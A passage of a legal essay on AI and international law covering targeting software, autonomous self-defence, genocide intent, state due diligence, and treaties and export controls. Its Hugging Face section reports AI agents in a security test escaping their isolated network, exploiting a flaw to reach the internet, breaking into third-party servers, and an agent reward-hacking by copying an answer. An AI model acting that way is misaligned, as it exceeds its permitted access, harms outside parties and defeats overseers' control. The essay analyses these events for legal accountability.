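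The officers said that the army approved widespread use of the list after staff manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had correctly identified the person's affiliation in about 90 per cent of cases. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 of them as militants. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so it may have attacked fewer than 3,700 of these people by mistake.

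According to this account, the software proposed people as targets, and officers approved the strikes with little independent checking. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The journalists documented a general practice but did not trace a particular death to one of Lavender's errors.

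If the officers' account is right, a claim based on precautions would be stronger than one based on distinction. An officer who trusted Lavender might honestly have believed that a civilian was a militant, and on Milanovic's view that could rule out a violation of distinction if the mistake was also reasonable. But the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and checking that the target was male would miss almost all of those errors. It is hard to call that check everything feasible to verify a target, at least where there was time to do more. If the military's account is right, analysts might have made reasonable mistakes after a proper review. A court would need the records of individual targets to decide between the two accounts.

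### Mistaken self-defence

A state can also use AI to decide whether to fight at all. Suppose it authorises an air defence system to fire without human approval. The system mistakes a neighbour's military patrol plane, flying lawfully over the sea, for the start of an attack and shoots it down. The main problem is that the state used force when there was no war and no attack to repel, rather than a failure of distinction, since a military aircraft would be a lawful target in wartime.

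The UN Charter does not specify how careful a state must be before it uses force in self-defence. On one reading, a state that responds to an imaginary attack breaks the ban on force, however careful it was, because Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

State practice gives some support to a more lenient reading. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make a state legally responsible, and several other states, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, appeared to agree. Milanovic tentatively concludes that the law might excuse an honest and objectively reasonable mistake, but only when someone reacts on the spot with no time to deliberate.

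If so, the state with the air defence system would have to show that it acted in good faith and that relying on the system was objectively reasonable. The system made its decision in seconds, so most of the evidence would concern what officials did before they switched it on. They could strengthen their case in several ways:

- using enough accurate and relevant training data;
- testing the system during development and again in realistic conditions;
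- reviewing whether it could use force only when necessary, and only as much as necessary;
- having friendly hackers try to break into it, and running it against other automated systems;
- requiring a very high level of confidence before deployment.

After an error, a reasonable government would switch the system off and retest it. The government should also have to prove that its mistake was reasonable, because it holds the records. There is a good case for requiring hacking trials and contests with other systems, since a false alarm could start a war, though states might not accept that these are part of ordinary reasonableness.

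If another country had sabotaged the weapon by corrupting its training data before the final tests, better tests might have revealed the problem. If it had hacked the weapon after the tests, despite good security, the state using the weapon might plead *force majeure*. But Article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility excludes that defence if the state contributed to the situation or assumed the risk of it, and hacking is an obvious risk for a weapon that runs on software.

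Two automated systems could also trigger each other. The patrol plane might be a drone that jams any radar tracking it, while the air defence system treats jamming as a hostile act. Each system might seem reasonable alone, but as such systems become common, governments will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen the encounter.

The ICJ has come closer to requiring intent when the question is whether a victim state may strike back. In *Oil Platforms*, decided in 2003, the United States claimed that it had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in self-defence after attacks on ships in the Persian Gulf. The court was not persuaded. In one incident, a missile hit the American-flagged tanker Sea Isle City. The court noted that, if Iran had fired the missile from over 100 kilometres away as alleged, it could not have been aimed at that ship and was programmed to hit some target in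 Kuwaiti waters. In another incident, a mine struck the tanker Bridgeton, but nobody had proved that Iran laid it "with the specific intention of harming that ship" or other American vessels.

Autonomous weapons often resemble that missile, because their users may choose an area and a type of target without choosing a particular ship. If this passage is read broadly, a state hit by such a weapon might have no right to respond in self-defence. William Taft, then the US State Department's legal adviser, objected that international law does not require specific intent.

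The passage supports a narrower conclusion, because the court was deciding whether the United States had been the victim of an armed attack, not whether Iran had broken the ban on force. It did not hold that accidental or poorly aimed force is lawful. Later in the same judgment, it accepted that mining a single military vessel might be enough to justify self-defence.

The neighbour whose plane was shot down could therefore have a legal claim but no right to retaliate. Even if an unintended shootdown can count as an armed attack, self-defence must be necessary. Bombing the air defence site would be hard to justify if its owner had immediately admitted the error, shut the system down and shared the evidence.

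### Genocide and the intent of a state

Intent matters most in genocide. The 1948 Genocide Convention lists acts such as killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, but these are genocide only if the perpetrators intend to destroy the group, in whole or in part, as such. Lawyers call this specific intent because it goes beyond the intent to kill. An army could knowingly kill thousands of people from one group without meeting this requirement.

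Governments rarely announce genocidal intent, so courts usually have to infer it. The ICJ requires fully conclusive evidence, and if a claimant relies on a pattern of conduct, genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from it. *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, May 2026) describes these standards as designed to make findings of genocide rare. The court found that Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide at Srebrenica, but not that Serbia did. In Croatia's case against Serbia, it found serious crimes on both sides but no genocidal intent.

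On 19 November 2026, the ICJ for the first time held a state responsible for committing genocide. It ruled nine to six for The Gambia against Myanmar over the Myanmar military's 2017 operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the court accepted that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

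The court kept both parts of its earlier test but changed how it applies them. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that a claimant does not have to identify a rigid or uniform pattern of conduct first. The judges considered the evidence as a whole, including long-standing discrimination, military-sponsored hate speech, the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, sexual violence, attacks on children and the systematic nature of the operations. Acts that are not themselves genocidal, such as driving people from their homes, could help show the purpose behind the killings.

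Myanmar argued that it had been fighting insurgents and that the evidence was also consistent with an aim of displacing or collectively punishing the Rohingya. The court found that none of these aims reasonably explained the evidence as a whole. It also held that genocidal intent can exist alongside a military objective. The six dissenting judges thought the majority had not excluded other reasonable explanations and had weakened the test by accumulating contextual evidence. They have a point, since the nine judges in the majority found only one reasonable inference even though six colleagues saw others.

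The court required less for the killings themselves. Aceris Law reports that the killings counted as intentional if the forces wanted to cause death or knew it was a likely consequence. This is a lower standard than the virtual certainty the International Criminal Court generally requires for results the accused did not want. A state that used a weapon knowing it would probably kill civilians might therefore meet the mental element for killing, but it would not have committed genocide unless it also intended to destroy the group.

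Software could produce a pattern of killing that looks genocidal. Suppose an army trains a targeting system on data about past insurgents, most of whom came from one ethnic minority. The system learns to treat that minority's villages and phone habits as signs of insurgency, and almost everyone it selects for attack belongs to the group. The killings would be selective, systematic and large-scale, as the killings in Myanmar were.

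The pattern alone should not be enough to establish intent, because biased training data would be another reasonable explanation. Systematic conduct by thousands of soldiers suggests a plan, since that many people are unlikely to act the same way by chance. The same conduct by thousands of copies of a program is weaker evidence of a plan, because copies with the same flaw will all act the same way.

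The evidence would be stronger if officials saw what the system was doing and kept using it. Even then, they might have been indifferent to civilian deaths without wanting to destroy the group. A court would need to look at what else the state did. A biased classifier cannot explain why soldiers committed rape, why the army spread hatred of the minority or why the government prevented survivors from returning. If officials had deliberately built ethnicity into the target profile, that would show that they meant to select targets by ethnicity, but not by itself that they wanted to destroy the group. The state could not defeat the claim merely by showing that some of the targets were real insurgents, since it could have aimed both to fight insurgents and to destroy the group.

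The Myanmar judgment makes it riskier for a government to try to protect itself by withholding training data and logs. The court was more willing to draw inferences against Myanmar because Myanmar controlled relevant evidence and had obstructed investigators, but it did not reverse the burden of proof. According to Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict*, the judgment binds only the two parties, but its reasoning can influence later cases. If a state blamed its software for the killings but refused to let anyone examine it, judges might no longer consider a software error a reasonable explanation.

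## A state's duty to prevent harm by private AI systems

Private companies build most of the world's advanced AI, and a company's conduct is not normally an act of its home state. But if an American company's AI agent breaks into a French hospital's network, the United States may have breached its own duty by failing to take reasonable measures against the break-in. Lawyers call this standard of care due diligence. A state breaches it through lack of care, so harm alone does not prove a violation.

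### Mines, smelters and pulp mills

In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than 40 sailors. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but in its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts "contrary to the rights of other States". *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, derives two conditions for this duty from the judgment. First, the state must know of the potential harm, and controlling the territory does not by itself prove that it knew. Second, reasonable action must have a real chance of preventing or reducing the harm.

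The Trail Smelter case is closer to the situation of an AI company. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada damaged farmland across the American border. In 1941, an arbitral tribunal declared that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury in another state. The tribunal also limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments to monitor them.

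In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina complained about a mill that a private company had built on the Uruguayan side of a shared river. The ICJ said that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and supervise private operators. It found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly before authorising the works but had not breached its duties to prevent pollution.

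Albania knew about a particular minefield, but the duty to prevent transboundary harm begins earlier, when a state knows or should know that an activity carries a serious risk. A government may know that companies are testing software that can hack, even if it has never heard of a particular hack.

In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the ICJ applied the duty of prevention to greenhouse gases. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the court required "stringent" due diligence, which includes precautionary measures, risk assessments and cooperation with other states. The opinion is not binding, but E-International Relations' *Climate Justice after the ICJ* (2025) describes it as an authoritative statement of obligations that already bind states. Because part of the opinion rests on customary international law, it also concerns states outside the climate treaties. Foster's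 *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* gives the example of the United States after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

Extending this reasoning from pollution to AI requires an extra step, because some of the harm an AI system can do, such as stealing data, is not physical. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. They might cover the harm if an AI agent shut down a power station, but probably not if it copied a ministry's files.

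In 2025, the International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic and appointed the New Zealand lawyer Penelope Ridings to lead the work. In her first report, in 2026, she acknowledged that the legal character of due diligence remains unclear. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) warned fellow members of the Commission against treating environmental law as a template for all other fields. The statement suggests a broad rule against allowing harmful activities, a more specific environmental duty of prevention, and due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state has complied with that duty. On this approach, a "stringent" standard for carbon emissions would not automatically apply to computer intrusions.

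The work will take years. Penelope Ridings's website lists a debate in the UN General Assembly's legal committee starting on 26 October 2026, and she is asking states for examples of their practice for a second report.

### The dispute over cyberspace

In 2015, a UN group of government experts adopted a voluntary norm on cyber operations. Under it, a state should not knowingly let anyone commit internationally wrongful acts from its territory by digital means. A 2021 report added that a state counts as knowing about such an act if it is aware of it or has been notified in good faith, and that it need not monitor all digital activity on its territory.

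Many governments consider due diligence in cyberspace a binding duty. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page of a cyber law guide from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, lists Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland as holding this view. The African Union adopted it in a common position in 2024. Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have described due diligence in cyberspace as voluntary. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed to make due diligence a general obligation.

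Britain argues that states would not have called the norm non-binding if they already considered it law. Israel adds, in its statement in the Cyber Policy Portal, that national computer emergency teams help each other, but only voluntarily, and that this is not enough to create customary law.

Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, call this debate needlessly all-or-nothing and argue that a patchwork of existing protective duties already applies to cyberspace, so states need not have agreed on a special cyber rule. I find this more persuasive than the British argument, since nobody asked for separate evidence that the Corfu Channel rule covers smelters. But major cyber powers still disagree, which makes it risky to rely on that rule in court, and even governments that accept a binding duty disagree about its content. Canada's voluntary version expects a state to act once it has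 knowledge. The versions accepted by Austria, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic also cover states that should have known.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran with reduced safeguards on a network that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models used Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages, as a message board. They later exploited a previously unknown flaw in the tool to get online.

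There they found exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a New York-based company that hosts AI models and datasets. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs.

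Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traced the intrusion to a malicious dataset that made the company's servers run the attacker's code. The company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events and found no tampering with its public models. It did not yet know whose agents had attacked it.

OpenAI said that the agents had been trying to complete their security tests. Its technical report also found that training may have encouraged them. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for success.

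The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". A lack of malicious intent matters for some crimes, but it would not be a defence to a claim of carelessness. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. No state had a claim against another, because both companies are American (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

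### If the servers had belonged to a foreign ministry

Suppose the 41 servers had belonged to another country's health ministry, and the ministry had reported the attack to American authorities when Hugging Face did. The US government did not direct the agents or adopt the attack afterwards, so Articles 8 and 11 would not make it an act of the United States. The other country would have to show that the United States had failed to exercise due diligence.

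The target state would first have to establish that the intrusion infringed its rights. The UN norm is hard to apply here because it refers to internationally wrongful acts, which a private company does not normally commit. One approach under the Corfu Channel wording is to ask whether the intrusion would have been unlawful if the United States had carried it out. Copying files resembles espionage, which international law does not clearly prohibit. Taking control of a ministry's servers is more likely to violate sovereignty, though states disagree about that.

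The harm may also have to be serious. Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions. The Czech Republic requires serious adverse consequences, which need not be physical, and mentions harm to healthcare facilities. The theft of four code repositories might not be serious enough, but the claim would be much stronger if the ministry had to take hospital records offline for a week while it rebuilt its servers.

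#### What the United States knew

OpenAI had received warnings weeks before the attack, but a company's knowledge is not automatically its government's.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the US government could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and going online without permission | Nothing specific, unless OpenAI reported it |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity, but staff let the test continue | Nothing specific, unless OpenAI reported it |
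| 11–13 July | The agents break into the servers | That such attacks were possible, but probably not that this one was happening |
| By 16 July | The victim has reported the attack to law enforcement | That unidentified AI agents had carried out an intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, informs the victim and makes the incident public | Whose agents were responsible |

People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). If the law requires actual knowledge, the United States therefore did not breach its duty during the intrusion.

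The "should have known" standard is stricter. Oyarzábal links it to the vigilance expected of a good government and argues that as technology improves, a state should be expected to know more. A government with America's technical agencies could hardly claim never to have considered that AI agents might escape a hacking test. Still, general awareness of a danger is weaker evidence than a report about a particular test, and the government apparently had no such report. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, noted that what policymakers learned about the breach depended on voluntary disclosure.

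This defence would be harder to use for a later breach. After July, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered real systems during tests, so governments now have public evidence that such tests can go wrong.

#### What it could have done

Before the breach, the United States could have required companies to isolate such tests, watch them continuously and report any escape. With a 72-hour reporting deadline, a regulator would have learned of the 27 June alert by 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion began, and could have asked OpenAI to stop the test.

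The state could also have reviewed its criminal law. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in Britain's 1990 computer misuse statute, which may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that goes on to hack others. If a state's law punishes only deliberate hacking, it gives the state's AI companies little reason to be careful.

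Once the victim had reported the attack, investigators could have requested account records from the public services the agents were using. The agents were still active, and on 19 July they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Austria considers informing the injured state the minimum that due diligence requires, so the US government would have failed to meet even that standard if it had identified the source and said nothing.

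#### The standard of care

Due diligence requires a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm, but not to succeed. Austria sets the standard at what can reasonably be expected of an average "good government" in light of the risks, and notes that this may change with technology. Other states would take a state's resources into account. Both considerations raise what is expected of the United States, which has more AI expertise than almost any other state and hosts many AI companies.

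States had no settled practice for supervising AI tests in July 2026, however, and a court might hesitate to condemn one government for lacking rules that most others also lacked. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop agents on their territory. It adds that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, which leaves a gap when agents behave unpredictably. I think that gap is small here because OpenAI had already seen the agents leave their test environment, even though nobody could have predicted that they would choose Hugging Face.

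#### What the ministry's government could claim

If the United States had breached its duty, the other state could ask for the usual remedies, including payment for the investigation and for rebuilding the servers. A useful guarantee against repetition would be a binding rule on how companies contain and monitor their tests, much as the Trail Smelter tribunal required instruments at the smelter.

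Compensation would cover only damage that the lack of care had caused. Regulation might have prevented the whole intrusion, but the claimant would have to show that the United States should have regulated. It would be easier to prove that the United States ignored a warning after 16 July, but the agents had already copied the files by then, so compensation for that failure would not cover the copying.

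The ICJ has been strict about causation. In 2007, it held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, but awarded no compensation because nobody had shown with sufficient certainty that Serbia could have averted the killings. The ministry's government would have a better argument, since OpenAI could have switched off its own test. But it would still need a court with jurisdiction. Without one, it would have to rely on countermeasures, which Denmark and the Czech Republic both treat as a possible response to breaches of due diligence. The ministry might recover its costs sooner by suing OpenAI in an American court.

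### A duty to prevent human extinction

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) defends the much broader claim that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues warn that advanced AI might pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and that people might be unable to stop it. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how likely this is, but consider the probability greater than zero and the harm irreversible. Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when serious or irreversible harm is possible. Druzin and colleagues regard this as a general principle of international law that now covers any existential risk. They combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as refrain from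 killing them, and conclude that governments must act before the science is settled. They point out that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI convention directly addresses extinction.

The most obvious weakness is the precautionary principle's uncertain legal status. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. International courts have been cautious about declaring it binding custom, even in environmental law, where it developed. Under its best-known formulation, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states shall not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes an excuse for inaction and helps a government justify regulation, but it does not specify which measures to take.

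The threshold is also too low. Almost any powerful technology has some chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and restricting AI could carry its own risks, for example by delaying medical research. A court would need a way to decide which possibilities are serious enough. The climate opinion could rely on decades of scientific assessments that governments had approved. No comparable assessments exist for the risk of extinction from AI, although insiders' warnings have become harder to dismiss. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10 per cent, and reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology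 leaders' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. The warnings are good evidence that governments have notice of a possible danger, but they do not establish how large it is.

The argument from the right to life is stronger. UN human rights experts interpret this right as requiring states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies. Extinction would kill everyone at home as well as abroad, so a government could not avoid this duty by arguing, as governments often do, that its human rights duties do not extend to people abroad. China, which has many of the leading AI companies outside the United States, has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, so a claim against it would have to rely on customary international law or another treaty.

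Even if the duty exists, Costa Rica's account of the Corfu Channel duty implies that a state breaches it only once the harm has occurred. If the harm were human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim. The climate opinion offers a way around this problem, because the court held that a state's duty to stop a wrongful act and not repeat it does not depend on proof of harm.

A claimant could also argue that a state breached a procedural duty. In Pulp Mills, the ICJ held that general international law may require an environmental impact assessment before an industrial project that could cause significant harm across a border. By analogy, a government might have to ensure that a company assesses the danger of losing control before it trains a much more capable model. The claimant would not have to prove the probability of extinction, and a state could breach the duty before any harm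 occurred. But this argument would extend an environmental rule to software, and Oyarzábal wants the Commission to justify that kind of step before taking it.

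## Treaties and export controls that already cover software

States may conclude treaties on almost any subject, provided the treaties do not conflict with a few fundamental rules such as the ban on genocide. Several existing agreements already cover software. They bind states, which must then control what their armies, companies and citizens do with it. Governments that find due diligence too vague a duty for AI could therefore write a more precise one into a treaty, if they agreed on its content.

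With software, it is hard to define what is forbidden and to detect it. The same program can do both harmless and harmful work, copying it costs almost nothing, and anyone who has a copy can publish it worldwide. Drafters have responded by regulating why people hold an item, what they do with code, its transfer across borders, or its use in war.

### Purpose and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which almost every state has joined, had to deal with dual-use items, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but it killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915. A ban on chlorine would have been absurd, and a list of banned poisons would have left out any not yet invented.

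The drafters instead adopted what lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The convention's lists of chemicals mainly determine what states must declare and open to inspection. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not on any list at the time, but it was still a chemical weapon.

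An AI treaty could similarly prohibit developing or keeping any model for the purpose of designing biological weapons, regardless of its size or how it was trained. Such a rule would still apply when engineers found new ways to build models.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already covers some uses of software. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed a drug discovery program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The program was not a chemical weapon, because the convention's definition covers chemicals, munitions and certain equipment for using them. But the convention also forbids states to develop chemical weapons, so a military laboratory that ran the program to find a new one would arguably be in breach before making any of the chemical.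 The researchers were not in breach, because they wanted to warn others about the danger.

The criterion would be harder to enforce against software, because the best evidence of a chemical's purpose is often its quantity. A laboratory with a few grams of nerve agent may be testing gas masks, but that would not explain several tonnes. One copy of a program is as useful as a thousand, so inspectors would have to rely on training data, logs and the identity of the users. If a company published a model for research, its own purpose would be lawful, and the rule would apply only to those who downloaded the model for a prohibited purpose.

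### Criminal law and hacking tools

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires its parties to criminalize certain conduct involving computers. About 80 states have joined, including the United States but not China or Russia. Article 6 creates an offence called misuse of devices. It covers anyone who intentionally and without right makes, sells or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as hacking, intending that someone use it to commit such an offence.

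The word "primarily" was a compromise, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001). The drafters thought the offence would be too hard to prove if it covered only programs designed exclusively for crime. They also rejected covering every program that a criminal might use, because guilt would then depend entirely on intent. The wording they chose usually excludes dual-use tools, and Article 6 separately protects authorised security testing.

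Selling access to a general-purpose model that can find security flaws is not misuse of a device, because its developer did not design it primarily for crime. The position is different for someone who retrains a published model to write ransomware and sells it to extortion gangs. That person has adapted the model for crime, while the company that published the original has not. This divides responsibility sensibly, but it works only after someone has caught the seller, and by then the gangs may have copied the model.

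Article 11 of the newer UN Convention against Cybercrime contains a similar offence. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, but it will enter into force only after 40 states have become parties, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) reported 95 signatures but three ratifications in early November. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam.

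Azerbaijan ratified with a reservation under which it will treat most misuse of devices as a crime only if serious harm results. The reservation does not cover trading in passwords and access codes. So even states that accept the same definition of a hacking tool may punish different people for distributing one.

Governments are already discussing additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China wants to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI, and that Russia's much longer list of offences includes the criminal use of AI. The European Union, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before creating new offences.

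The sceptics have the better argument about ordinary hacking. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention is neutral about technology, so breaking into a computer is the same offence whether or not the hacker used AI. The convention more plausibly has a gap for accidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, because its offences require intent. The Chinese and Russian proposals on AI, as Anjum and Abdalla describe them, also concern deliberate wrongdoing.

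### Transfers and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Export controls restrict what can be sent abroad, usually by requiring a government licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 coordinates these controls among 42 states, including Russia but not China. It is soft law. The participants agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use items, and each applies the lists through its own legislation.

In December 2013, the participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software", after journalists and researchers had reported that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The definition covers software specially designed or modified to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside.

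The participants controlled the products used to generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. In export law, technology includes information, so the controls affected security researchers as well as spyware companies.

A researcher who discovers a flaw in a phone often writes a short program, called an exploit, to prove that the flaw is real. The researcher then explains how the exploit works to the manufacturer, which may be in another country. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software and so require an export licence. A spyware company might need one licence for each customer, but a researcher might need one for each new correspondent, even when criminals are already using the flaw.

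When the United States proposed rules to apply the controls in 2015, it received more than 200 comments, many from worried companies and researchers. That year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal risk. The US government dropped its proposal and sought to renegotiate the controls with the other participants.

In December 2017, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement changed their 2013 controls on intrusion software to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also replaced the broad word "operation" with "command and control", so that the controls focused on products for running an attack. The United States issued its own version of the rules only in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision. AI changes much faster than that, so a similar list for AI would need a quicker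 way to correct mistakes.

Wassenaar's lists also exempt software and technology in the public domain, which means that anyone may pass them on freely. The exemption protects open research, and a licence would achieve little once anyone could get a copy. Oddly, a researcher might therefore need a licence to send an exploit privately to a colleague abroad but needs none to post it on a public website.

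### Reviewing software before using it in war

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a weapons review. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

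Nothing in Article 36 limits it to physical objects. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, includes software among the means of cyber warfare if people use it, or intend to use it, to attack. A program that disables an enemy air defence network therefore needs a review. The software in an autonomous weapon also needs one because it determines what the weapon will strike.

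Decision-support systems are harder to classify. A payroll program is not a means of warfare just because an army uses it. A program that ranks buildings as targets does not fire anything, but its errors can determine who dies. The better view is that a state should review such a program, because lawyers cannot assess how an air force will choose targets if they ignore the software that proposes those targets. The reviewers should also consider the people who use the program, including how long an officer has to check each proposal.

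The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews recommends a new review if a state modifies a weapon after approving it. States could not practically do this for every minor software update, such as a corrected spelling mistake in a menu. A practical test for requiring a new review would be whether the update changes what the weapon can do or undermines the evidence the reviewers relied on.

An update can improve software's average performance but still make it worse in a way that matters legally. Suppose reviewers test a classifier on 1,000 civilian buildings, of which 50 are schools.

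| Version | Civilian buildings it mistakes for targets | Schools among them | Overall error rate | Error rate for schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30 | 2 | 3% | 4% |
| Updated | 20 | 8 | 2% | 16% |

An engineer who looked only at the overall rate would install the update everywhere, but a lawyer who saw the last column would want another review and might forbid using the weapon near schools. A weapon that keeps learning in the field is even harder to review, because its behaviour may change after every mission. The state could freeze the software between reviews, or approve limits on how far learning may change that behaviour.

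Because software can be copied, one approval can cover thousands of identical systems, which makes a good review more valuable, but a faulty update can reach all of them overnight. Article 36 also handles dual use and open publication fairly well because it applies to the state that adopts the weapon. An army that builds a publicly available model into a drone has to review the drone, whatever the model's developers intended.

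The weakness is that each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and no international body checks the results. States have discussed more detailed reviews of autonomous weapons as part of the proposed rules on them.

### The American control on model weights

An AI model consists of its weights, which are numbers learned in training, and the code that runs them. Weights are an obvious object for export controls because a company can store them in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without the company's permission.

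The United States introduced such a control in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau would normally refuse applications. It made an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, if they took specific security measures and did not send the weights to places such as China.

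The bureau worried most about copying. It reasoned that if anyone diverted a set of weights even once, it would be difficult to stop them spreading across the world. The arithmetic supports this concern. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need

10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 145 days to reach the threshold. If the finished model had a trillion weights and each took up two bytes, the file would be two terabytes. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about 27 minutes.

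The bureau relied on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, which companies already planned in advance. It called training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures. However, better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, as the bureau acknowledged when it explained why unpublished models were ahead of published ones.

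The rule did not restrict published weights. At the time, the bureau knew of no published model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the moment. A company might therefore need a licence to sell its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for anyone to download. The rule also let customers abroad use American models over the internet, since the weights stayed on the company's servers.

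The control never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the administration's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". However, the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new regulation formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026.

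### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

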